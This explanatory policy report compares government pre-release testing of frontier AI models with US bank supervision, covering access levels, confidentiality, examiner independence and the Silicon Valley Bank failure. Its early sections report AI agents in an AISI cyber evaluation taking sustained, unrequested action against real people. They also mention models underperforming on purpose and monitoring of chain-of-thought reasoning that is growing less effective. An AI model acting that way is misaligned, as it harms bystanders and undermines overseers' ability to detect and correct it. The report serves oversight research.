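# Government Access to Frontier AI Models Before Release: Keeping the Examiners Independent

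## What government testing before release involves

Some governments test new artificial intelligence models before their developers release them. Officials look mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon, and they check whether the developers' precautions work. Britain and the United States both run such tests, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers.

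The British tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was also first called the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by late 2026 was using a longer name abbreviated as CAISSI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were unreleased at the time, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

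Officials who test models before release get their material from the companies they are judging, and they answer to a government that may prefer a particular result. Either pressure can undermine even a technically sound test.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, sets it at performance no more than a year behind the best models on a broad set of general tests. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as newer models improve.

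After its main training run, a model is highly capable but refuses few requests. The developer then adds safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests and building filters that scan what users type and what the model writes back. Staff also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the model copying itself without human help, and compare the results with thresholds the company has set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published policies of this sort. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, when, to whom and with which safeguards. In practice the steps overlap, and a model may keep changing while outsiders are testing it.

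Cyber misuse is the most immediate reason for a government to test a model before its developer decides whether to release it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could perform cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice in 2023, and in 2025 the first models completed tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. The same skill also helps defenders, and a government that learns of it early has time to warn them.

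The worry with biological and chemical weapons is that a model will give attackers specialist help they would otherwise lack. Governments have an advantage over companies in testing for this, because realistic tests require knowing particular routes to harm and who might take them, and much of that knowledge is secret.

Loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, used to be the most speculative item on the list, but AISI has since had a case in its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, beyond anything the task called for. The testers had given the agents internet access to mirror what an attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous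 capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring AISI put in place before resuming most of its work. Testing before release is therefore risky, and whoever does it needs good security.

There is some evidence that government testing helps. *Frontier AI Auditing* credits AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, called the science "too nascent" to certify a model as safe. A clean result means only that the testers did not find a problem with the access and limited time they had.

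### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside testers might be allowed to see, from the model's answers alone to its inner workings.

In the shallowest form of testing, a tester sends queries to the finished product, safeguards included, and reads the answers. If the model writes working attack code for a tester even once, it can do so for a customer. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or may have it and refuse, and a cleverer prompt might get around the refusal. Testers can also try only a small fraction of the inputs that users could, so the result depends heavily on their ingenuity.

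Testers can see more of what a model can do when its safeguards are removed. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. Testing this version matters even if nobody will ever sell it, because users do find ways round safeguards. Testing it alongside the finished product also shows how effective the safeguards are. AISI asked for both versions in 2024, together with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The result is still an estimate, because a determined attacker with better tools might get more out of the same model than the testers did.

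Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading the raw text helps a tester tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, declining to do it, or doing badly on purpose. It can also expose a plan to misbehave. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that testers who read it will still miss some misbehaviour, and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might not last. That warning looks justified. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent, and found that many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore probably weaker evidence that a model is behaving well than it was a year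 ago.

Examiners can learn things from internal documents and staff that they can't learn by querying the model, such as whether the training data included dangerous biology or whether the company's own testers got a worse result. The most limited form of disclosure is an assurance, as when OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full internal reports and test transcripts let an outsider check such a statement. Talking to the company's evaluators also helps, because they know which techniques bring out the model's abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers might use some dangerous systems only internally, or offer them only to certain customers, in which case tests of public products would miss them.

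The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. A tester with full access to them can watch the model's internal activity, alter it, and retrain the model towards a chosen goal. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who used these methods to find dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed. This level of access provides the strongest evidence that a model lacks an ability, though not proof, and it also carries the greatest risk of theft. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface, or by inviting them on site.

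The levels do not always build on one another, since a company might share its documents but withhold the raw reasoning. Time also matters, and a tester may well learn more from a month with a helpful-only model than from a few days with the weights. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated checks take one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, and that a full attempt by experts to break a model can take several weeks.

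### Five questions about any arrangement

Levels of access describe what testers can see, but not who controls that access. The answers to five questions show who controls it, for bank examiners as much as for AI testers.

1. What is the legal footing? It may be a statute, an executive order, a contract or an informal understanding, and some of these are easier to undo than others. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023; President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.
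2. Who may see the results? Companies speak more freely when findings stay confidential. Confidentiality also makes it harder for anyone outside to notice that an examiner missed something, or found it and did nothing.
3. Can the company refuse? In Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners receive them. They may say no. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do.
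4. What can examiners compel? This differs from the right to refuse. A law might oblige a company to submit its model and still leave it free to withhold internal test reports, or to keep its staff away from interviews.
5. What does a finding do to the release? It might block the release, delay it, oblige the developer to fix something, or merely inform a decision that the company makes alone. Formal powers are only part of the answer. The American review is voluntary, yet the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

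### Independence from whom

A tester is independent of the company if it can report unfavorable findings without risking its access, its income or its staff's future jobs. AISI lacks part of that protection. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, but notes that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. A developer that dislikes a finding can therefore stop sending models, though this doesn't show that AISI has ever softened one. Third parties can also press developers to withhold models. The Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of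 AI models* (2026).

Political independence means that the examiners' own superiors, elected leaders and their staff, do not direct what examiners find or publish. CAISI shows how informally this independence can be lost. An Associated Press story of November 2026, which PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report to a White House office, outside the normal chain of command. The version ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) noted that by then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

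Protecting examiners from the influence of AI companies can make them more dependent on the White House. The White House forced out a CAISI director, Collin Burns, after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. One could defend the removal as a precaution against capture, the tendency of an overseer to serve the firms it oversees, but it also showed any successor that the job lasts only as long as the White House wishes.

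The state's other interests are easier to overlook because they can affect testing without anyone interfering. Governments buy AI, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency waiting for a model has some reason to hope that the tests go smoothly.

Governments also promote their own industries, and CAISI is assigned to do this as well as test models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include evaluating American models for security risks, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. These duties conflict because a damaging finding about an American model would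 help the foreign regulators CAISI is instructed to resist.

Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to assess how models might serve offensive as well as defensive cyber operations. A tester who finds a model unusually good at breaking into systems might want the model fixed, or might want to keep the capability for offensive use. The director of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence, both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. There is also no one outside the agency to notice if its operational needs have biased its judgement.

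### Why banks, and where the comparison is weak

Bank supervision offers the longest experience with these problems. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, describes supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it, and traces both to the oversight of banks. The resemblance to AI is fairly close. Outsiders never see the loan files that show a bank's true condition, and safeguards and trade secrets similarly hide a model's abilities. In both industries, a few very large firms account for much of the danger, products change faster than legislators can write rules, and the damage from a failure spreads well beyond the firm. Wills also finds supervision in aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, but banking is a useful comparison because it has a long record of examiners working inside firms on confidential terms, including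 occasions when that went wrong.

The legal arrangement is different for banks, though. A bank needs a charter, a government licence to operate, and it relies on public deposit insurance and emergency central bank loans. Supervisors can therefore withhold something the bank needs, and the public has an obvious claim to inspect its accounts. AI developers generally need no licence to train a model and have no comparable guarantee. Wills would close part of this gap with the equivalent of a charter, a law forbidding certain activities, such as training above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

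Bank examiners also share a definition of capital, even if they argue over how much a bank has, and they have decades of loan losses to compare. There is no agreed measure of how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon. In 2024, AISI was only beginning to work out which test results should count as crossing a threshold. Without agreed measures, it is easier for a company to dispute a finding or for a political superior to slant it.

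The last weakness concerns whether a missed problem can be corrected later. A bank examiner who misses something can find it at the next examination, and supervisors can then order the bank to raise capital, or close it and pay out the insured depositors. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise restrict it or switch it off. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the copies can't be recalled. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI has assessed that model, but only an examination before release could have changed the outcome.

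## How US bank examiners get access and keep it confidential

American bank examiners can demand access, while AI testers have to ask for it. Three federal agencies employ most of these examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks, including most of the largest. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own those banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines the other state-chartered banks.

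### One examination, from letter to report

The OCC doesn't need a national bank's agreement to examine it. Under section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller appoints examiners, who examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. Section 1820(d) sets a minimum of one full-scope, on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At the largest banks, the OCC keeps teams in residence and spreads the annual examination over many narrower reviews, such as a review of the bank's lending against office buildings.

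The review begins with a letter that sets out its scope and asks for loan files, internal risk reports and the minutes of the committee that approved the loans. Although the letter is worded as a request, section 481 gives an examiner power to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank", so the bank cannot withhold a file because it is commercially sensitive. An examiner who notices something odd can also investigate it in other departments.

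The agencies narrow their searches by policy. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Michelle Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks from the first letter onwards. Examiners who follow that advice will sometimes ask for less than the law allows.

Some of the papers will contain legal advice. Ordinarily, a company that shows a lawyer's memo to an outsider risks losing the right to keep it from everyone else, and a customer suing the bank could then demand a copy. Section 1828(x), which Congress added in 2006, removes that risk by letting a bank give a privileged document to its supervisor and keep the privilege against other people. Banks and agencies have long disagreed on the separate question of whether the supervisor can insist on seeing the document. No comparable statute protects an AI developer that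 gives CAISI a lawyer's memo about a model's risks.

On site, the examiners read a sample of the loan files, redo the bank's estimates of which borrowers will pay, and interview the lending officers. Section 481 lets them question any officer or agent of the bank under oath, though most interviews are ordinary conversations. The law, as published on the Federal Reserve's website, gives them the same power to question the staff of a national bank's affiliates, which are companies under common ownership with the bank. If an affiliate refuses, the bank can lose its charter. The Bank Service Company Act also lets the OCC examine outside firms that perform banking services for a bank.

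If a bank resists, the examiners can legally compel cooperation. Section 1820(c) lets them take testimony under oath and, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, use the powers in section 1818(n). Those include subpoenas for documents and witnesses, which a federal court can enforce. Wilful refusal to comply is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Corruptly obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years under section 1517 of title 18.

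A case from West Virginia shows why examiners need to check what a bank tells them. In 1999, OCC examiners at the First National Bank of Keystone asked the outside companies that collected its loan payments what they held, and learned that roughly half a billion dollars of loans on the bank's books did not belong to it. They would have taken longer to discover this if they had relied on the bank's own statements. Investigators later dug up bank records on a senior executive's ranch, and a jury convicted her of obstructing the examination.

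Examiners seldom need a subpoena for a routine review, partly because a bank has a lot to lose by annoying them. They rate the bank's condition in their report, and Bowman explained that a poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and borrowing costs and make it harder to get an application approved.

At the end of an examination, the examiners discuss their conclusions with management and write the "full and detailed report" to the Comptroller that section 481 requires. The report records minor observations, which the bank may choose whether to act on, and matters requiring attention (MRAs), which management must correct. It ordinarily stays secret, but section 481 allows the Comptroller to publish it, after giving 90 days' notice, if the bank hasn't satisfied the Comptroller within 120 days of receiving the recommendations.

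### Who may see the report

The bank receives a copy of the report, but the report is the Fed's property under the Fed's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, as of July 2026). The rules classify it as confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports, letters from examiners, investigators' requests for documents and anything "derived from or related to" them. If a bank manager summarises a matter requiring attention (MRA) in an email to a colleague, that part of the email is confidential supervisory information too.

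A bank may show its own business records, such as a spreadsheet of missed loan payments, to anyone, although the copy in the Fed's files is confidential. So it can tell investors that its office borrowers are in trouble, and securities law may require it to, but it can't tell them that examiners criticised the loans. Investors normally learn of such criticism only if it leads to a final enforcement order, which is binding and which the agency must by law publish.

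The banking group's directors, officers and employees may see findings when their work calls for it. Outside lawyers and auditors may see them as well. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) dropped the need for prior written approval before a bank shares findings with these outside lawyers and auditors, a change that, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn, brought the Fed closer to other regulators. Consultants and technology suppliers may see findings they need for their work if they sign a contract accepting the restrictions, and the bank must keep a record of what it gives them.

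Anyone else, such as a journalist, an investor or a company thinking of buying the bank, has to write to the Fed's general counsel and show a "substantial need" for the information that outweighs the need for secrecy. Most other government bodies must also apply, explain why they can't get the information elsewhere, and promise not to pass it on. The bank regulators share more freely with one another. They have to, because when the Fed supervises a national bank's parent company, the law requires it to rely "to the fullest extent possible" on the OCC's examinations of the bank.

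Under the Fed's rule, a bank employee who receives a subpoena for this material must tell the Fed, attend the hearing and "respectfully decline" to answer. The employee must keep declining even if a state court orders an answer. Only an order from a federal court, in a case where the Fed had a chance to object, ends that duty.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request, but its eighth exemption lets them withhold material related to examination reports on financial institutions. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington read the exemption broadly. It reasoned that publishing frank comments about a bank's weaknesses might damage the bank and would make banks cooperate less with examiners. The OCC (2026) treats an examination report as confidential even if the bank no longer exists.

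Judges have developed a bank examination privilege for lawsuits, where FOIA doesn't determine what a party can obtain. The privilege lets an agency withhold its examiners' opinions and recommendations, and the bank's replies, but not plain facts. A judge can override it after considering how much the documents matter to the case, whether the same evidence exists elsewhere, and whether disclosure would make future examiners timid. The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank can't waive it, even to show the judge a favourable report.

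### Fees and the limits on the Treasury

The OCC is the most useful of the three agencies to compare with CAISI because it is part of the Treasury, and CAISI is also part of a department run by a member of the president's cabinet. Congress has given the OCC two protections that CAISI lacks.

The OCC is funded by mandatory fees from the banks it examines. The law doesn't treat these fees as government funds, so Congress can't threaten the agency's budget each year over an unwelcome finding. Under older provisions in the notes to the U.S. Code, every national bank paid the same annual rate, plus an additional charge if it was examined more than twice in a year. The OCC now sets fees mainly by the size of the bank and adds a surcharge for banks in poor condition. The Fed pays for supervision out of its own income, and the FDIC pays out of its insurance funds.

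But fees can make an agency dependent on the firms that pay them, especially if those firms can leave. American banks can change regulators by changing their charters. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision. A tester that depended on fees from four or five AI developers would be hurt even more if one of them left.

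The other protection limits the Treasury Secretary's power over the OCC. Under section 1 of title 12, the Comptroller works under the Secretary's "general direction", but the Secretary may not delay or prevent an OCC rule. The Secretary also may not intervene in any matter or proceeding before the Comptroller, including an enforcement action, unless another law specifically allows it. In the office loan example, the Secretary could give a view on how the OCC should treat commercial property, but could not lawfully tell it to drop a finding against the bank.

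The secrecy rules reinforce this, because banks can't freely take their complaints to the Secretary, and it is hard to intervene in a finding you have never seen. Senator Bill Hagerty (2026), a Republican from Tennessee, called this "an unnecessary constraint" in a letter to the regulators. He asked them to let any bank show its findings to the Secretary and members of Congress in confidence. That would help Congress discover abuses, but it would also let a well-connected bank appeal to politicians against the examiners. And because banks would choose what to disclose, politicians would hear mainly about the findings that banks disliked.

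The law is better at stopping interference in individual cases than at keeping the administration out of supervision generally. In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told bankers that his department "intends to play a greater role in financial regulation", as Banking Dive reported. In a later speech, *A Reset on Liquidity Regulation*, he credited the Treasury with having "coordinated a fundamental reset of financial regulation". Such coordination needn't break the law if the agency heads agree to it.

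Section 1 also restricts only the Secretary, not the president. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review. The order covers the Fed's rules on banks but not its decisions on interest rates. The president can also remove a Comptroller who resists the White House.

### What secrecy hides

Secrecy is supposed to get examiners information they couldn't compel. A subpoena produces the documents an examiner knows to ask for, but it won't prompt a risk manager to mention an unrecorded worry about next year's loan losses. The law against obstruction doesn't punish people for failing to volunteer such worries either. The OCC argues that bankers would hold back if their remarks could become public. Examiners might also soften their criticism for fear of starting a run. Secrecy can also give a bank time to fix a problem before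 its depositors panic.

Hagerty accepts that confidentiality helps banks and examiners speak candidly, but argues that regulators have abused it. His main example is cryptocurrency. Under its previous chairman, Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC sent banks letters telling them to "pause" or "refrain from providing" services related to digital assets. Because the letters counted as confidential supervisory information, the banks couldn't publish or easily challenge them, and many gave up the business. The FDIC released the letters in February 2025, under new leadership.

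There was a reasonable argument for caution about crypto. Customers withdrew much of their money from Silvergate, a bank that specialised in serving crypto firms and investors, and in March 2023 it announced that it would close. But the FDIC could have made that argument openly, in a proposed rule that banks and crypto firms could contest. Instead, it influenced how a whole industry behaved through letters that outsiders couldn't read. Whatever the merits of the policy, this is good evidence that secrecy can let supervisors make policy without announcing it.

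In Hagerty's other case, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused in 2022 to tell Senator Pat Toomey why the bank had revoked a financial firm's account with the central bank. She said the reason was confidential supervisory information, but according to Toomey's staff, she had previously acknowledged that it wasn't. If their account is right, she applied the label after she was asked an awkward question. FOIA doesn't support such a refusal, because it states that its exemptions are not authority to withhold information from Congress.

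Bowman, who runs supervision at the Fed, has made similar criticisms. She said the rules can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors", and that banks hesitate to warn one another about new kinds of fraud because part of the warning might be confidential. Bank employees worry about prosecution because, if a finding is government property, disclosing it without permission might count as stealing it.

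Supervisors can reply that their work is still subject to checks, even though it is kept from the public. Since 1994, Congress has required each banking agency to offer banks an internal appeal against examiners' findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can look at examination records. When a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, the agency's inspector general must review how the agency supervised the bank and publish the results. But a bank may hesitate to appeal against examiners who will return the next year, and the inspector general's review comes only after the fund has lost money.

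### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The agencies have started to relax confidentiality. The Fed published operating principles for its supervisors in October 2025, and in December released one of the manuals its staff use to supervise the largest banks. These documents describe how examiners are supposed to work, but not what they found. The FDIC in June 2026 and the OCC in August went further by proposing rules that would let banks share many findings without asking first. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 5 October 2026 as the closing date for comments on both. The table compares the main recipients under the OCC's existing rule and the two proposals.

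| Recipient | OCC rule before the proposal | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the same group | Parent company only | Yes, including foreign ones | Yes |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | Yes | US firms, with a confidentiality agreement | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Consultants and technology suppliers | Some consultants | US firms, with a confidentiality agreement | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement |
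| Candidates for top jobs | OCC permission needed | One at a time for each post, with an agreement | After a job offer, with an agreement |
| Possible merger partners | OCC permission needed | A limited number, with an agreement | A limited number, with an agreement |
| Trade associations | OCC permission needed | For pooled anonymous data or advocacy, with an agreement | FDIC permission needed |

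The OCC would also stop claiming ownership of business records that a bank holds for its own purposes. A bank could share a business plan stored on its own computer, but the copy it gave to examiners would stay confidential. The OCC would also remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rules, because it thinks the threat deters lawful disclosure. It could still refer an extreme case to the Justice Department.

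The proposal is stricter in at least one respect. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), service providers would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as though the bank were doing the work itself. The firm expects this to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors, though as a law firm it has an obvious interest in the matter.

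Simpson Thacher also describes a new procedure for banks to share findings with other government agencies. A bank would give the OCC 15 days' notice before sending findings to the Fed or the FDIC, and 30 days' notice before sending them to any other agency. The OCC could object during that time. The procedure appears to let banks send findings to the Treasury. If so, the Comptroller would have to decide whether to stop a bank from complaining to the Treasury Secretary.

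The main gain for the public is that both agencies would generally stop withholding records after 25 years. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will be out of date. Historians would benefit, but records from the 2008 financial crisis would not begin to open until 2033, far too late to correct a supervisor who was making a mistake.

The provision for trade associations could do more to expose arbitrary demands while they still matter. At present, a bank that receives an odd instruction can't tell whether its competitors received the same one. Each bank saw only its own letters from the FDIC about crypto. If banks had been able to pool those letters, they would have seen that the FDIC was applying a policy. The provision would also help banks organise against demands that were justified but expensive.

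Secrecy has also failed through ordinary security lapses. In *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, and its allies complained of breaches at regulators that exposed more than 148,000 messages containing supervisory information. Their joint letter (SIFMA, 2025) also cited an inspector general's finding that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal supervisor, lacked controls on who could see such material. Banks have no right to refuse examiners, so they cannot keep their secrets out of poorly protected government systems.

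In July 2026 the three agencies responded by agreeing on special handling for highly sensitive material. For example, examiners could read documents at the bank instead of copying them to government computers, and keep access throughout the examination (FDIC, 2026). AI developers can protect a model's weights in much the same way. The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours, unless the law prevents it. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, noted that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours.

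The OCC proposal would do much less about weak supervision than about harsh supervision. It would let a bank show an examiner's finding to its lawyers and trade association, which the bank has good reason to do if it thinks the examiner was unreasonable, but no reason to do if the examiner was too lenient. Its depositors and ordinary shareholders would want to know about lenient supervision, but neither proposal lets them see a current finding.

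## Silicon Valley Bank: findings that did not lead to action in time

Lenient supervision usually comes to light only after a bank fails. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had told its managers about serious weaknesses well before then, but had not forced the managers to act when the problems went unfixed.

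### From a comment to an order

A finding starts with little force, and examiners can add to it in steps. They may skip some steps or take several at once.

| Step | What it means for the bank | How the bank can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal comment ("supervisory observation") | It may ignore the comment | No need to |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Management must correct the problem, but the finding carries no penalty of its own | Appeal within the agency |
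| Rating downgrade | Higher insurance premiums and closer scrutiny | Appeal within the agency |
| Limits on growth | The agency can refuse a merger or a new branch | Reapply, or go to court |
| Informal agreement | The bank signs commitments that a court won't enforce | Decline to sign |
| Enforcement order | Binding, normally public and backed by fines | Hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Closure | The authorities take over the bank and appoint the FDIC to wind it up | Court challenge, usually after the event |

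Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 overall, and separately on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). A poor rating can delay a merger, so a bank in a hurry to complete one has a strong reason to fix whatever its examiners have criticised.

Bank regulators' power to take binding action comes mainly from section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code. If an agency concludes that a bank is breaking the law or engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice", it can order the bank to stop and repair the damage. The bank is entitled to a hearing first. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order immediately, and the bank has ten days to challenge it in a federal district court. Fines for reckless conduct can reach $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. Most banks consent to an order without a hearing.

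Section 1831o leaves the agencies less choice. It sorts banks by how much capital they have and requires the agency to act when a bank falls into a lower category. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital and restrict its growth. If a bank has almost no capital left, the agency must normally close it within 90 days.

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026), Tarullo describes how the early Comptrollers could close a national bank that broke the law but could do little else. Closure was often too severe, so they tolerated the breach. Congress gradually added intermediate steps, giving the agencies power in 1966 to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and in 1978 to fine banks. An AI regulator that could only block a release would have the same difficulty with any finding too minor to justify blocking it.

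The OCC (2026) confirmed in a rule it issued with the FDIC that failing to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To order a bank to act, an agency has to establish separately that the bank's conduct is unsafe or illegal. Examiners therefore have to build a second case and persuade their superiors to bring it.

### What the examiners found at SVB, and when

SVB quadrupled in size within a few years as its customers raised money from investors and deposited it. The bank put much of this money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. These were almost certain to be repaid, but the market price of a long-dated bond falls when interest rates rise, because newer bonds pay more. SVB's customers were also unusually likely to withdraw their money, because about 94% of deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. If many of them withdrew at once,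 SVB would have to sell bonds at a loss to pay them.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review within seven weeks of the failure, along with examination letters it would normally keep secret. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. The Fed blamed SVB's directors and managers first, but it also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about the ones they found.

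Until 2021, the Fed supervised SVB under its programme for regional banks. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), supervision under that programme did not evolve with the bank's risks. SVB then grew large enough that the Fed moved it to a bigger supervisory team with more demanding standards.

In November 2021 the new team issued six findings on liquidity, a bank's ability to raise cash when it needs it. These covered SVB's stress tests and emergency funding plans, among other things. In May 2022 the team issued findings that the bank's board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate. SVB also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

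From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals, as projected by its own stress test. It didn't have enough. The examiners appear to have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was "operational" and not "real", and they took no action. When SVB's models gave worrying results for liquidity and interest rates, the bank changed the models' assumptions and carried on as before. Tarullo comments that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine", but the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly.

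The inspector general's findings, reported in the ABA Banking Journal, show that SVB kept a satisfactory overall rating until August 2022. Examiners then lowered the rating from 2 to 3 and started work on an informal agreement, which they had not delivered when the bank failed seven months later.

Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk in earlier years, but they made no formal finding until November 2022, when they issued one about the bank's interest-rate models. By then the Fed had raised its own rate by three-quarters of a point four times that year. The examiners also planned to lower SVB's rating for market risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

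On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank told regulators to expect another $100 billion of withdrawals on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The inspector general estimated that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion, according to a summary on beSpacific.

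SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. The examiners had seen that it was badly run. But the number of findings is a poor guide to how much danger they saw, because the finding on interest-rate models was only four months old and was just one of many that management was supposed to be correcting.

The automatic rules did not help either. SVB reported capital well above the legal minimum, so section 1831o never required regulators to act. The capital rules allowed all but the largest banks to ignore a fall in the price of bonds they hadn't sold. SVB reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but its equity would have been about minus $3 billion if its bonds had been valued at market prices.

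### Why the examiners were slow

Barr's review partly blamed a change in Fed policy that had encouraged less assertive supervision. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called such conclusions the most interesting and most nebulous in the review. They call for some caution because Barr was partly judging the policies of a predecessor appointed by the other party. But Tarullo, a former Fed governor, reads the inspector general's report similarly, as suggesting that the Fed's leaders had made formal action harder to start.

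Tarullo thinks examiners would be prone to this kind of failure even under leaders who wanted them to be strict. Such leaders send examiners lists of priorities. Examiners work through the list because their superiors can check whether they have, which leaves little time for a danger that isn't on it. If they pursue one anyway and their superiors overrule them, they lose standing with colleagues and with the bank. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why the fear of a bank failure doesn't outweigh these pressures. They generally told him that a failure was unlikely and some way off, while ignoring the leadership's priorities would damage a career immediately.

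Political pressure adds to the bias towards leniency. In 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected when the agencies proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many with heavy losses on such loans.

The evidence from SVB fits this account but can't confirm it. The published reports seldom show who raised a concern and who overruled it. They also describe only failures, and hindsight makes it easy to see which warning should have counted. Some of the delay may have had simpler causes, such as inexperienced staff, or may have resulted from capture.

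### Does supervision change what banks do?

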